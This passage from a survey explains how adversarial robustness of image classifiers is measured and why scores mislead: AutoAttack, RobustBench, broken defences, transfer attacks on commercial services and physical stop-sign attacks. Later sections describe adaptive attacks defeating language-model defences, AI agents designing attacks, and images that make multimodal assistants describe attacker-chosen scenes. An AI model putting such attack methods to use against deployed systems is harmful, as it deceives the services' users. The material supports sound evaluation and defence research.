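On the model trained with extra unlabelled images, one attack accounted for nearly all the successes, and the other three together added only one more image in 10,000. On the bilateral model, the attacks succeeded on partly different images, so robust accuracy against all four combined is almost two points lower than against the strongest single attack. FAB failed completely on the k-winners-take-all model, where the most effective attack was the black-box one, which has no access to the model's internals.

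Croce and Hein tested 49 non-randomised models with AutoAttack and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The paper cites a well-known evaluation checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which AutoAttack can't supply because it runs the same attacks on every defence.

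### Attacks that only send queries

Square Attack simulates an attacker who has no copy of the model but can send it images and read the scores it returns. Some services return only the final label, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has attacks for that case too, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a failed change came close to working.

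These attacks usually break fewer images than gradient attacks with the same budget. Square left the first model in the table with 66.63% accuracy, against 59.53% for the full set. The gap was much wider on a 2019 model for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where Square left 46.8% and the full set 27.6%. For a company that keeps its model private and limits queries, the gap gives some idea of how much protection secrecy adds. It doesn't measure worst-case robustness, and an attack that made more queries or used them more efficiently would narrow it. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier leaderboard based on a label-only attack tended to overstate robustness, even compared with the defenders' own tests.

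If a query attack beats the gradient attacks, that suggests the gradients are misleading, since more information shouldn't make an attacker weaker. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. This happened with the k-winners-take-all model. When Croce and colleagues reran Square on it from many random starting points, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

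### Why a failed search gives only an upper bound

Write $R$ for the true robust accuracy on a given set of test images, and $R_A$ for the share of those images that the model still gets right after attack $A$. For every image the attack breaks, the tester has an altered copy that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the mistake. None of those images can count towards $R$. The attack may have missed a damaging change to some of the others, so

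$$R \le R_A.$$

Adding another attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, which is why AutoAttack counts the worst result for each image instead of averaging over attacks.

A broken image therefore proves a weakness under the stated threat model, but an image can survive simply because the search missed an adversarial example that exists. Computing $R$ exactly would remove this uncertainty, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as networks grow.

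Measured robust accuracy exceeds true robust accuracy by different amounts for different models. On eleven ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack left robust accuracies 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower than a 100-step PGD attack did on the same 1,000 images. The ranking also changed, with one model scoring higher than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

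In other cases the bound is tight. RobustBench records that a newer attack lowered the score of the top model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard from 42.67% to 42.66%. This suggests that other attacks would not lower it much, though a new kind of attack could still do so. For one CIFAR-10 model, a mathematical proof provides a lower bound by guaranteeing robustness on 32.24% of test images. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, the model's accuracy without any attack is only 44.73%.

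The bound also applies only to the images tested. The model in the 50-image demonstration scored 52% there but 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images, because the 50 happened to include many that were easy to attack. Shortcuts in the attack raise scores instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

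### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench applies this procedure to published defences. Developers submit a paper and normally the model's weights, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those whose outputs are partly random, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower score in a separate column as the "best known" robust accuracy.

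These are the top entries by best known robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Budget | Top model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

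The leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 misclassifies about 6% of images with no attacker present, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 20%. That is still much better than ordinary training, since the ordinary models that RobustBench lists for comparison have a robust accuracy of 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Nearly all of the progress comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 to cut their digit network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. A 2018 model trained this way with PGD scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the best score in early 2021 was 66.56%. The current leader was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

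The top of the leaderboard has barely changed since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model newer than 2024 among the 186 that RobustBench listed for these four budgets. He also found that the robust models' ordinary accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of normally trained models of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The ImageNet leaderboard doesn't show this loss, because the ordinary model it lists is an older and smaller design that scores 76.52%, less than the robust leader.

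Which model ranks first depends on which attacks are counted. Bunzel ranks by accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse models first, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already robust network. Attacks better suited to that operation lower the best known figures to 73.10% and 58.92%, and MeanSparse no longer ranks first on either dataset.

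A higher score reported outside the RobustBench leaderboard isn't necessarily a new record. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a model with random internal starting states. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so they used a version of AutoAttack made for such models. They caution that the result isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

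### Other budgets and other measures of size

Each of these scores applies to a single budget. The toy model's answer is safe at 0.08 and flips at 0.1, but a test at 0.1 alone wouldn't show that the attack fails at a slightly smaller budget. A real model's score can also change abruptly. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had an accuracy of 92.82% without an attack, but its robust accuracy was 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. Someone who saw only the score at 4/255 might think the model was moderately robust.

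Attacks that search for the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification, such as FAB and two of the attacks in SecML-Torch, avoid part of this problem. They measure the size of that change for each image, so the tester can plot robust accuracy for every budget at once. The curve is still an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller change.

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ tests each allow some changes to an image that the other forbids. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the leaderboard's $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That $\ell_2$ budget lets a single colour value move by half the brightness range, about 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. The 84.97% and 73.71% in the table therefore show only that the best models do better against $\ell_2$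 attacks at this particular pair of budgets, not that $\ell_2$ attacks are easier to resist in general.

The toy model behaves the same way. Under $\ell_2$, the worst change lowers the score by the budget times $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 2.29. A budget of 0.1 leaves a score of 0.07, so the answer does not change, although the same budget under $\ell_\infty$ was enough to flip it.

Robustness to one type of attack can carry over to others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained models to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes and then attacked them under $\ell_1$ (the sum of all changes) and $\ell_2$. Small modifications to the architecture and training improved resistance to the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks even more than to the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Robustness did not carry over in Talluri's tests, however, so they had to run the additional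 attacks to find out whether it would in their models.

Image changes that aren't designed to fool a model can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of blur, noise and weather, so judging these models' overall robustness by the fog result would be just as misleading as judging it by their leaderboard scores.

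## How far robustness scores can be trusted

A high robust accuracy may reflect a robust model or just a weak attack. When researchers attacked published defences again with more care, they found that most of the original scores were far too high.

### How a defence can score well by spoiling the search

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and a defence can make that gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The gradient may be missing or wrong, it may change at random, or it may vanish or explode in a very long computation.

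A defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because such a small change leaves the encoding the same, the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. But a brightness of 0.71 becomes 1111111000, and enough of these changes across an image can change the model's answer. The developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack they had built for this defence. Athalye and colleagues got a usable gradient from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and their attack reduced the figure to 0%.

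Randomness in a defence can also inflate its robustness score. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a change that fooled the model on one random version often failed on the next. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy when they attacked a small, fixed set of versions, and they dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it all ten times they tested it.

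A randomised defence's robustness score depends on whether a single error over repeated tries counts as a successful attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined one such defence that misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time. At 10% per try, submitting the same image 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one error. If one error counts as success, an attacker can usually succeed without altering the image.

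Some robustness scores are too high because the attack stopped searching too early. One defence combines several deliberately dissimilar models, and its developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy using attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% just by taking larger steps, and to 10% with 250 steps. More steps than that made no difference, but repeated runs lowered the score to 7%, and a different type of attack, also repeated, lowered it to 0%. A score that stops falling as steps are added may therefore show only the limit of that kind of attack.

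A search can also optimise for the wrong goal. In another defence, a classifier picks a class, and a separate detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. An attacker needs to fool only the classifier and that detector. The original test also tried to raise the scores of other detectors, which wasted part of a small budget. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%.

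### Twenty-two defences, attacked again

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not mathematically proven. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 0% for four, 5% for one and 9% for another. They partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%.

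The other two defences used adversarial training, and the team could not lower their developers' claimed scores. The better known of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 2018 model of this type still scores 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard under stronger attacks, so some early scores have held up quite well.

Adding a weak defence to a sound one can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The developers had trained the model on examples from an attack that didn't work properly, so it never learned to resist a better one.

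Developers then changed how they tested. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that faced an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked 13 recent defences from three top conferences, one for each distinct idea, and circumvented all 13. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

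| Defence | Original robust accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble of dissimilar models | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| One detector per class, used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

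(The budget was 8/255 or almost exactly that, except for the ensemble, where it was about a third as large.)

The defences deserve little credit for the better results in the bottom three rows. The mixing defence was added to a model that already had 42.5% robust accuracy. The two below it ended up less robust than models with ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the original tests hadn't shown that the underlying ideas work, not that the ideas are worthless.

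The k-winners-take-all result also shows how much a tailored attack can add to a standard one. Even with extra random starts, the attacks in AutoAttack left a model with this defence at 7.40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack around the defence's erratic gradients and reduced accuracy almost to zero.

Across the two studies, 20 of the 22 defences lost most or all of the robustness they had seemed to add. The defences aren't a random sample, and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies. But the results are easy to confirm using the altered images. The developers of 12 of the 13 defences in the 2020 study acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

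*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has withstood these attacks, but it scales poorly to large models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

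Designing such attacks has required experts, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it cannot be automated. AI agents have since begun to design them. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri summarises, one agent broke 75% of the defences presented as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Another agent broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the rates are probably higher now.

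### AttackBench: grading the attacks

An attack can be weak because its design is poor or because its code is. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured both by grading attacks instead of models. The study collected versions of 20 gradient-based attacks from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and from the inventors' own code. This gave 102 implementations, with versions for different measures of perturbation size counted separately. The study ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. Both groups included ordinary and defended models.

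Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A simple attack uses two passes per step, a forward pass to compute the model's answer and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so it gets about 1,000 steps. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks need several passes per step and others restart many times. The researchers generally kept each implementation's default settings. They recorded the best altered image each implementation found during the run, since some return only the last one.

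To grade an attack, they plotted the model's robust accuracy at every budget, not just one. A good attack makes this curve fall quickly, which leaves a small area under it. For comparison, they drew a best-known curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. The optimality of an attack is then

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

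where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the area under the best-known curve. An attack that matches the best-known result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.08, and the area under the best-known curve is the average of the four changes, 0.05. A weaker attack needs changes of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 for the first three images and fails on the fourth, which therefore counts as 0.08. The area under its curve is 0.06, so its optimality is (0.08 − 0.06)/(0.08 − 0.05), or 67%.

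At a budget of 0.05, this weaker attack gives the correct robust accuracy of 50%, because it still makes the model misclassify two of the four images. At 0.07 it also gives 50%, while the best-known results give 25%. A test at a single budget can therefore miss a serious weakness in the attack.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each way of measuring the size of a change scored between 93% and 98%, where 100% means matching the smallest changes found by any of the attacks tested. No attack reached 100%, so combining several would find more weaknesses than any one alone. Even a score of 100% would not show that an attack had found the smallest possible changes, because those are unknown.

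### When two teams run "the same" test

Implementations of the same attack sometimes scored alike and sometimes differed widely. The simple one-step attack scored about 63% under $\ell_\infty$ in all five libraries that Cinà and colleagues list for it. Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_1$ (the sum of all changes) in its inventors' code, but about 26% in ART. The gap was smaller under $\ell_\infty$, where it scored 97.5% in its inventors' code and 77.5% in ART.

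The researchers traced the $\ell_1$ gap to a default setting. ART started the attack from five random points and the inventors' code from one, so ART used up its passes before it had tried the smaller budgets. But the extra starting points should make the attack stronger for a team that tests one budget and has no limit on passes. Cinà and colleagues also tested versions from 2024 or earlier, and ART has had new releases since.

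On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% under $\ell_2$ and 39.1% under $\ell_\infty$, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the ratio-based loss, which still works when cross-entropy gives no useful gradient.

Two teams could therefore both report "Auto-PGD on ImageNet" results for the same model and publish different robust accuracies, even if neither made a mistake. Always using the original code wouldn't have helped, because it did well on one dataset and badly on the other. The teams can settle the disagreement by exchanging their altered images, since any image that fools the model counts against it, whichever program produced it.

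Outright errors in attack code are also common. Cinà and colleagues found implementations that crashed on certain inputs. Foolbox's version of one attack fooled the models on only 38–43% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the size of the change, when a working attack should reach 100%. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar fault in a defence's own test code. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another. Because this gap was so unusual, they read the code and found that the developers' version of PGD was missing a step.

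AttackBench covers only image classifiers and gradient-based attacks, so it can't show whether tools for text or malware have the same problems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues) recommends auditing an attack's implementation before relying on its results, which seems sound advice for any tool.

### Testing with only one measure of size

Even a flawless attack can mislead if it covers only one type of change. Besides the experiment on ten CIFAR-10 models described earlier, Talluri's Auto-ART paper reviews nine sources and lists eight assumptions that those sources rely on without testing. Talluri considers two the most dangerous: that a fixed set of attacks represents safety, and that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness.

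The review's main evidence against the second assumption is a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy in each model's worst result was below random guessing, even where the average had improved.

Talluri's own experiment supports this. The ten models' robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several measures of perturbation size than under $\ell_\infty$ alone, and 23.5 points lower for the worst measure. The average and worst case therefore differ by 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives this gap as 23.5. The models did worst against $\ell_1$ changes.

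The true drop at the same budgets may be larger, because the only $\ell_1$ attack Talluri names in the setup is EAD. In AttackBench, the best version of EAD scored 70% on CIFAR-10, against 93% for the best $\ell_1$ attack. On the other hand, Talluri built the tool, chose the nine sources and matched the gaps found in them to the tool's modules, and so had an obvious interest in finding that ordinary tests fall short. The direction of the result is still credible, since Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds, but someone else needs to confirm the exact size of the drop.

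### What fixed test suites are good for

Even if adaptive attacks are the real test, running the same standard attacks on every model is useful because the results of adaptive attacks are hard to compare. If one team reduces a defence to 10% accuracy and another team leaves a different defence at 40%, the first defence may be weaker, or the first team may just be better at attacking. A fixed suite removes that uncertainty by treating every model alike, and it takes little enough effort to run often.

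Fixed suites are particularly useful for catching regressions, which are changes that make a new version of a model worse. Suppose a company retrains its classifier every month and runs the same attacks on the same images each time. If robust accuracy falls from 61% to 52%, the new version has weaknesses that these attacks didn't expose in the old one, and the company has the altered images as evidence. Auto-ART can run such tests automatically and fail any version that misses a set threshold.

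If a model's robustness score rises from 61% to 70%, the model may have become more robust, or its gradients may have become less useful to the attack. Developers who try many versions and keep the one that scores best will also tend to favour models that resist the particular attacks in the test suite.

Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on what the test covers. Talluri gives the example of a 40% pass mark and a model with 70.69% robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$. Subtracting the 23.5 points leaves about 47%, which still passes. With a 50% pass mark, the same model would pass or fail depending on whether the tester had looked at more than one measure.

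Tramèr and colleagues consider attacks that ignore the defence helpful sanity checks, but recommend putting those results in an appendix and using adaptive attacks in the main evaluation.

### Checks that make a score credible

Several checks can reveal a failed search without any new attack. Most of them come from Athalye and colleagues, and the 2020 re-evaluations supply good examples:

- **Raise the budget until the attacker can do anything.** Accuracy should collapse. The error-correcting-code defence still scored nearly 40% when every pixel could move by half the brightness range. That is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no model can name the right one of ten classes for 40% of identical grey squares.
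- **Compare strong attacks with weak ones.** Something is wrong if one step beats many, if random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails, or if an attacker without access to the model beats one with access. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against images prepared on a different model.
- **Give the search more time and more starting points.** For the defence with one detector per class, 200 steps and ten restarts lowered the score of Tramèr and colleagues' attack by only one more point, which suggests that their search was close to finished.
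- **Ask whether people could do as well.** One defence for handwritten digits had a reported accuracy of over 75% with 55 pixels changed. Earlier research had found that 25 changed pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

A model can pass all of these and still be easy to break, so a credible evaluation also includes a serious adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define this as an attack designed after the defence is final, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack, because the revised defence may be fitted to the old one. Capping the attacker's computing time doesn't count as a defence. Athalye and colleagues consider a model that takes ten seconds to break only as robust as one that takes one second.

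Finally, other people need the code, the model's weights and a precise claim to be able to prove the score wrong. A precise claim would be one such as "This model classifies at least 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker with full access can change each colour value by up to 8/255." Besides the tool versions, the report should give the attack's loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the rule for counting success if the model is random. Anyone who doubts the 60% can then start from the strongest attack tried so far and look for a better one.

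## Whether attacks found in tests work on other models and in physical settings

Most of the robustness scores discussed so far come from conditions that favour the attacker. Real attackers trying to fool a company's private image service need an attack that works on a model they have never seen. A sticker has to work through a camera, and an altered bank record still has to look like one a bank could hold.

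### Why an attack on one model can fool another

The toy model with three input values shows why an attack prepared on a surrogate model can also work on the target. Its weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, and it gave a stop sign a score of 0.30. Lowering the first and third values by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 made it answer "speed limit". Suppose another company trains its own model on other photographs and ends up with weights of 1.8, −1.3 and −0.2, and a score of 0.25 for the same sign. The same change gives

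$$0.25 - 0.1 \times (1.8 + 1.3 - 0.2) = 0.25 - 0.29 = -0.04,$$

so this model also answers "speed limit". The attack moved the third value in the wrong direction for the new model, but the two models agree about the other values, which matter more.

A third model, with weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2, also gives the sign a score of 0.25. The change lowers that score only to 0.15, so the model's answer stays the same. An attacker with full access, however, could lower the score by 0.40. This model is easier to fool than the other two, and the attack failed only because the attacker had prepared the change on an unsuitable surrogate.

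The usual explanation for transfer between real networks is that networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same features, so they draw the boundaries between classes in similar places. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on which shared parts matter. The experiments used LLaVA, a design that connects a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a language model, and varied the encoder while keeping the language model the same. Altered images transferred well between encoders of the same family and poorly between families, so sharing a language model helped the attacker very little.

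Similarity between two models can't fully explain how well attacks transfer, because it is the same in both directions while success rates can differ. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images prepared on one CLIP model fooled another CLIP model 83.52% of the time when the task was to find the right caption. They fooled ALBEF, a model of a different design, only 32.01% of the time. Images prepared on ALBEF fooled the first CLIP model, the one used to prepare the earlier images, 62.33% of the time. Either ALBEF is a better surrogate or it is harder to fool, and these numbers aren't enough to tell which.

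### Four commercial vision services

Most early transfer experiments used small academic models as both surrogate and target. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogate models, training methods and attacks into 180 settings. They altered the same 200 photographs of ten kinds of object in each setting and sent the resulting 36,000 images to the services. They ran a similar experiment on services that classify a person's gender.

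Commercial services return several labels from their own vocabularies, each with a confidence score. One service labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. These labels are reasonable, so Mao and colleagues listed acceptable labels for each object by hand. They ignored labels below 50% confidence from Google and Amazon, and below 10% from the other two services. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained.

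The misclassification rate, averaged over the settings with the main family of surrogates, was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services because they depend on ten kinds of object and on the handmade lists. An attacker who picked a setting at random would usually fail, but each extra attempt takes almost no resources.

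The team also checked six rules of thumb from laboratory research:

| Laboratory rule | On the commercial services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than attacks with many steps | Held |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Held in part: targeted attacks sometimes transferred too |
| A larger limit per pixel greatly improves transfer | Held in part: the $\ell_2$ size of the change mattered far more |
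| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed: a medium depth was sometimes best |
| Surrogates from one network family, VGG, are better than the rest | Failed: no family stood out |
| A wider gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores improves transfer | Failed: the gap in probabilities was a better guide |

Attacks with many steps are stronger against the model they were built to fool, but they seem to exploit peculiarities that other models don't share. This makes it hard to predict transfer from an ordinary robustness test. An attack library's most powerful attack may therefore be a poor choice for estimating the risk from attackers who can't see the model's internals.

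Using a surrogate pretrained on a large image collection made untargeted attacks on the object services slightly less successful and targeted attacks slightly more successful. If such a surrogate were simply more similar to the targets, both kinds of attack should have improved. Mao and colleagues conclude that model similarity is not a well-defined concept, at least for predicting transfer.

Mao and colleagues' most surprising result came from an attack that used no gradients. They randomly moved every colour value up or down by a tenth of its range, and repeated this until the surrogate made a mistake or they ran out of tries. The resulting images produced misclassification rates between 16.5% and 39.1%, higher than each service's average over all the settings. They take this as a sign that the $\ell_2$ size of the change matters a great deal. It may also mean that part of the measured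 transfer was the services' ordinary difficulty with noisy images.

### How the rules of a transfer test move the result

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a high success rate may have little to do with a weakness the models share if the attack can distort the image heavily and any wrong answer counts as a success. The paper proposes a budget of 4/255 per colour value for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted ones, and it compares models only on inputs that all of them handle correctly before the attack. Most targeted attacks almost never succeed under the smaller budget, so the same attack can look dangerous or harmless depending on the budget chosen.

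Tests also make transfer look weaker than it is when they prepare attack images on an undefended surrogate model. This is the normal practice, but an attacker can choose a defended surrogate instead. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats the choice as a game between attacker and defender. Compared with requiring an undefended surrogate, letting the attacker choose the type raised the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10, to 3.73 times as large, and by 4.22 points on ImageNet, to 2.15 times as large.

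*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks. Two papers that both report a 60% transfer rate may have used different surrogate models, perturbation budgets or rules for counting success, so the rate is hard to interpret without those details.

### Transfer to current multimodal models

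Multimodal models take pictures as well as text, and the best-known commercial ones are available only through an interface. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three freely available CLIP models to prepare images that would make other systems describe a scene of the attacker's choice instead of the one in the picture. The attack's success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial systems, and was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

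With the same three surrogates, two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. Someone who tested the ten systems with only those methods would have estimated the risk at about half of what the newer attack revealed. Nie and colleagues also found that letting the models reason for longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes strengthened the attack.

This seems to contradict *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tested more than 40 models and found that image jailbreaks rarely transferred between them. But a jailbreak has to make a model ignore the restrictions on its behaviour, whereas Nie and colleagues only had to change what the model appeared to see. An image that reliably does the second may still fail at the first. The LLaVA experiments fit this explanation, because transfer depended on the vision encoder and hardly at all on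 the language model.

### The dispute over road signs

The move from an image file to a camera brings its own losses, and in 2017 researchers disagreed about whether anything would be left. One side's position is clear from the title of *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Lu, Sibai and colleagues. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, a detector, on the photographs. (A detector finds objects in a whole scene and labels each one, while a classifier gives one label to one picture.)

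At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of the signs altered with a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres the rates were 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues argued that a car approaching a sign would capture images of it from many distances and identify it correctly most of the time.

The experiment had weaknesses. At 1.5 metres, YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. When the team used a sign classifier instead to create the alterations, one attack became more effective with distance. YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 7% and 30% at 1.5 metres. A coarse pattern can survive distance better than a fine one. Lu's team also used standard attacks, none of which were designed to withstand a change of viewpoint.

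*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern over many simulated views. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier identified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another incorrect object in 16, and as a turtle in two. The method was less effective on a baseball, which was classified as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Alterations generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of views.

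Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign as they intended in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

In October 2017, Lu's team replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from Eykholt's experiment. They reported that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, but gave no success rates because they thought the videos made the result obvious.

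Lu and colleagues argued that Eykholt's classifier was easier to fool than a detector because it received pictures already cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is never quite accurate, so the pattern's position within the box varies. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings as a clue. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible.

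Two months later, Lu and two of the same colleagues themselves fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), though they needed large changes to the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then adapted their own attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Outdoors, YOLO missed a stop sign covered by an altered poster in 72.5% of frames, and one with stickers in 63.5%.

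The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which hadn't been used to prepare it. Indoors, it fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames and YOLO in 85.6%. Outdoors, the rate fell by 13 percentage points for YOLO and by 46 points, to 40.2%, for Faster R-CNN. Changing both the model and the setting can evidently weaken an attack more than changing either one, so a test that changes only one may overestimate how well the attack works when both change.

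Lu's team was right about the attacks that existed when they ran their tests, but "no need to worry" was a prediction about future attacks, and new attacks proved it wrong in less than a year.

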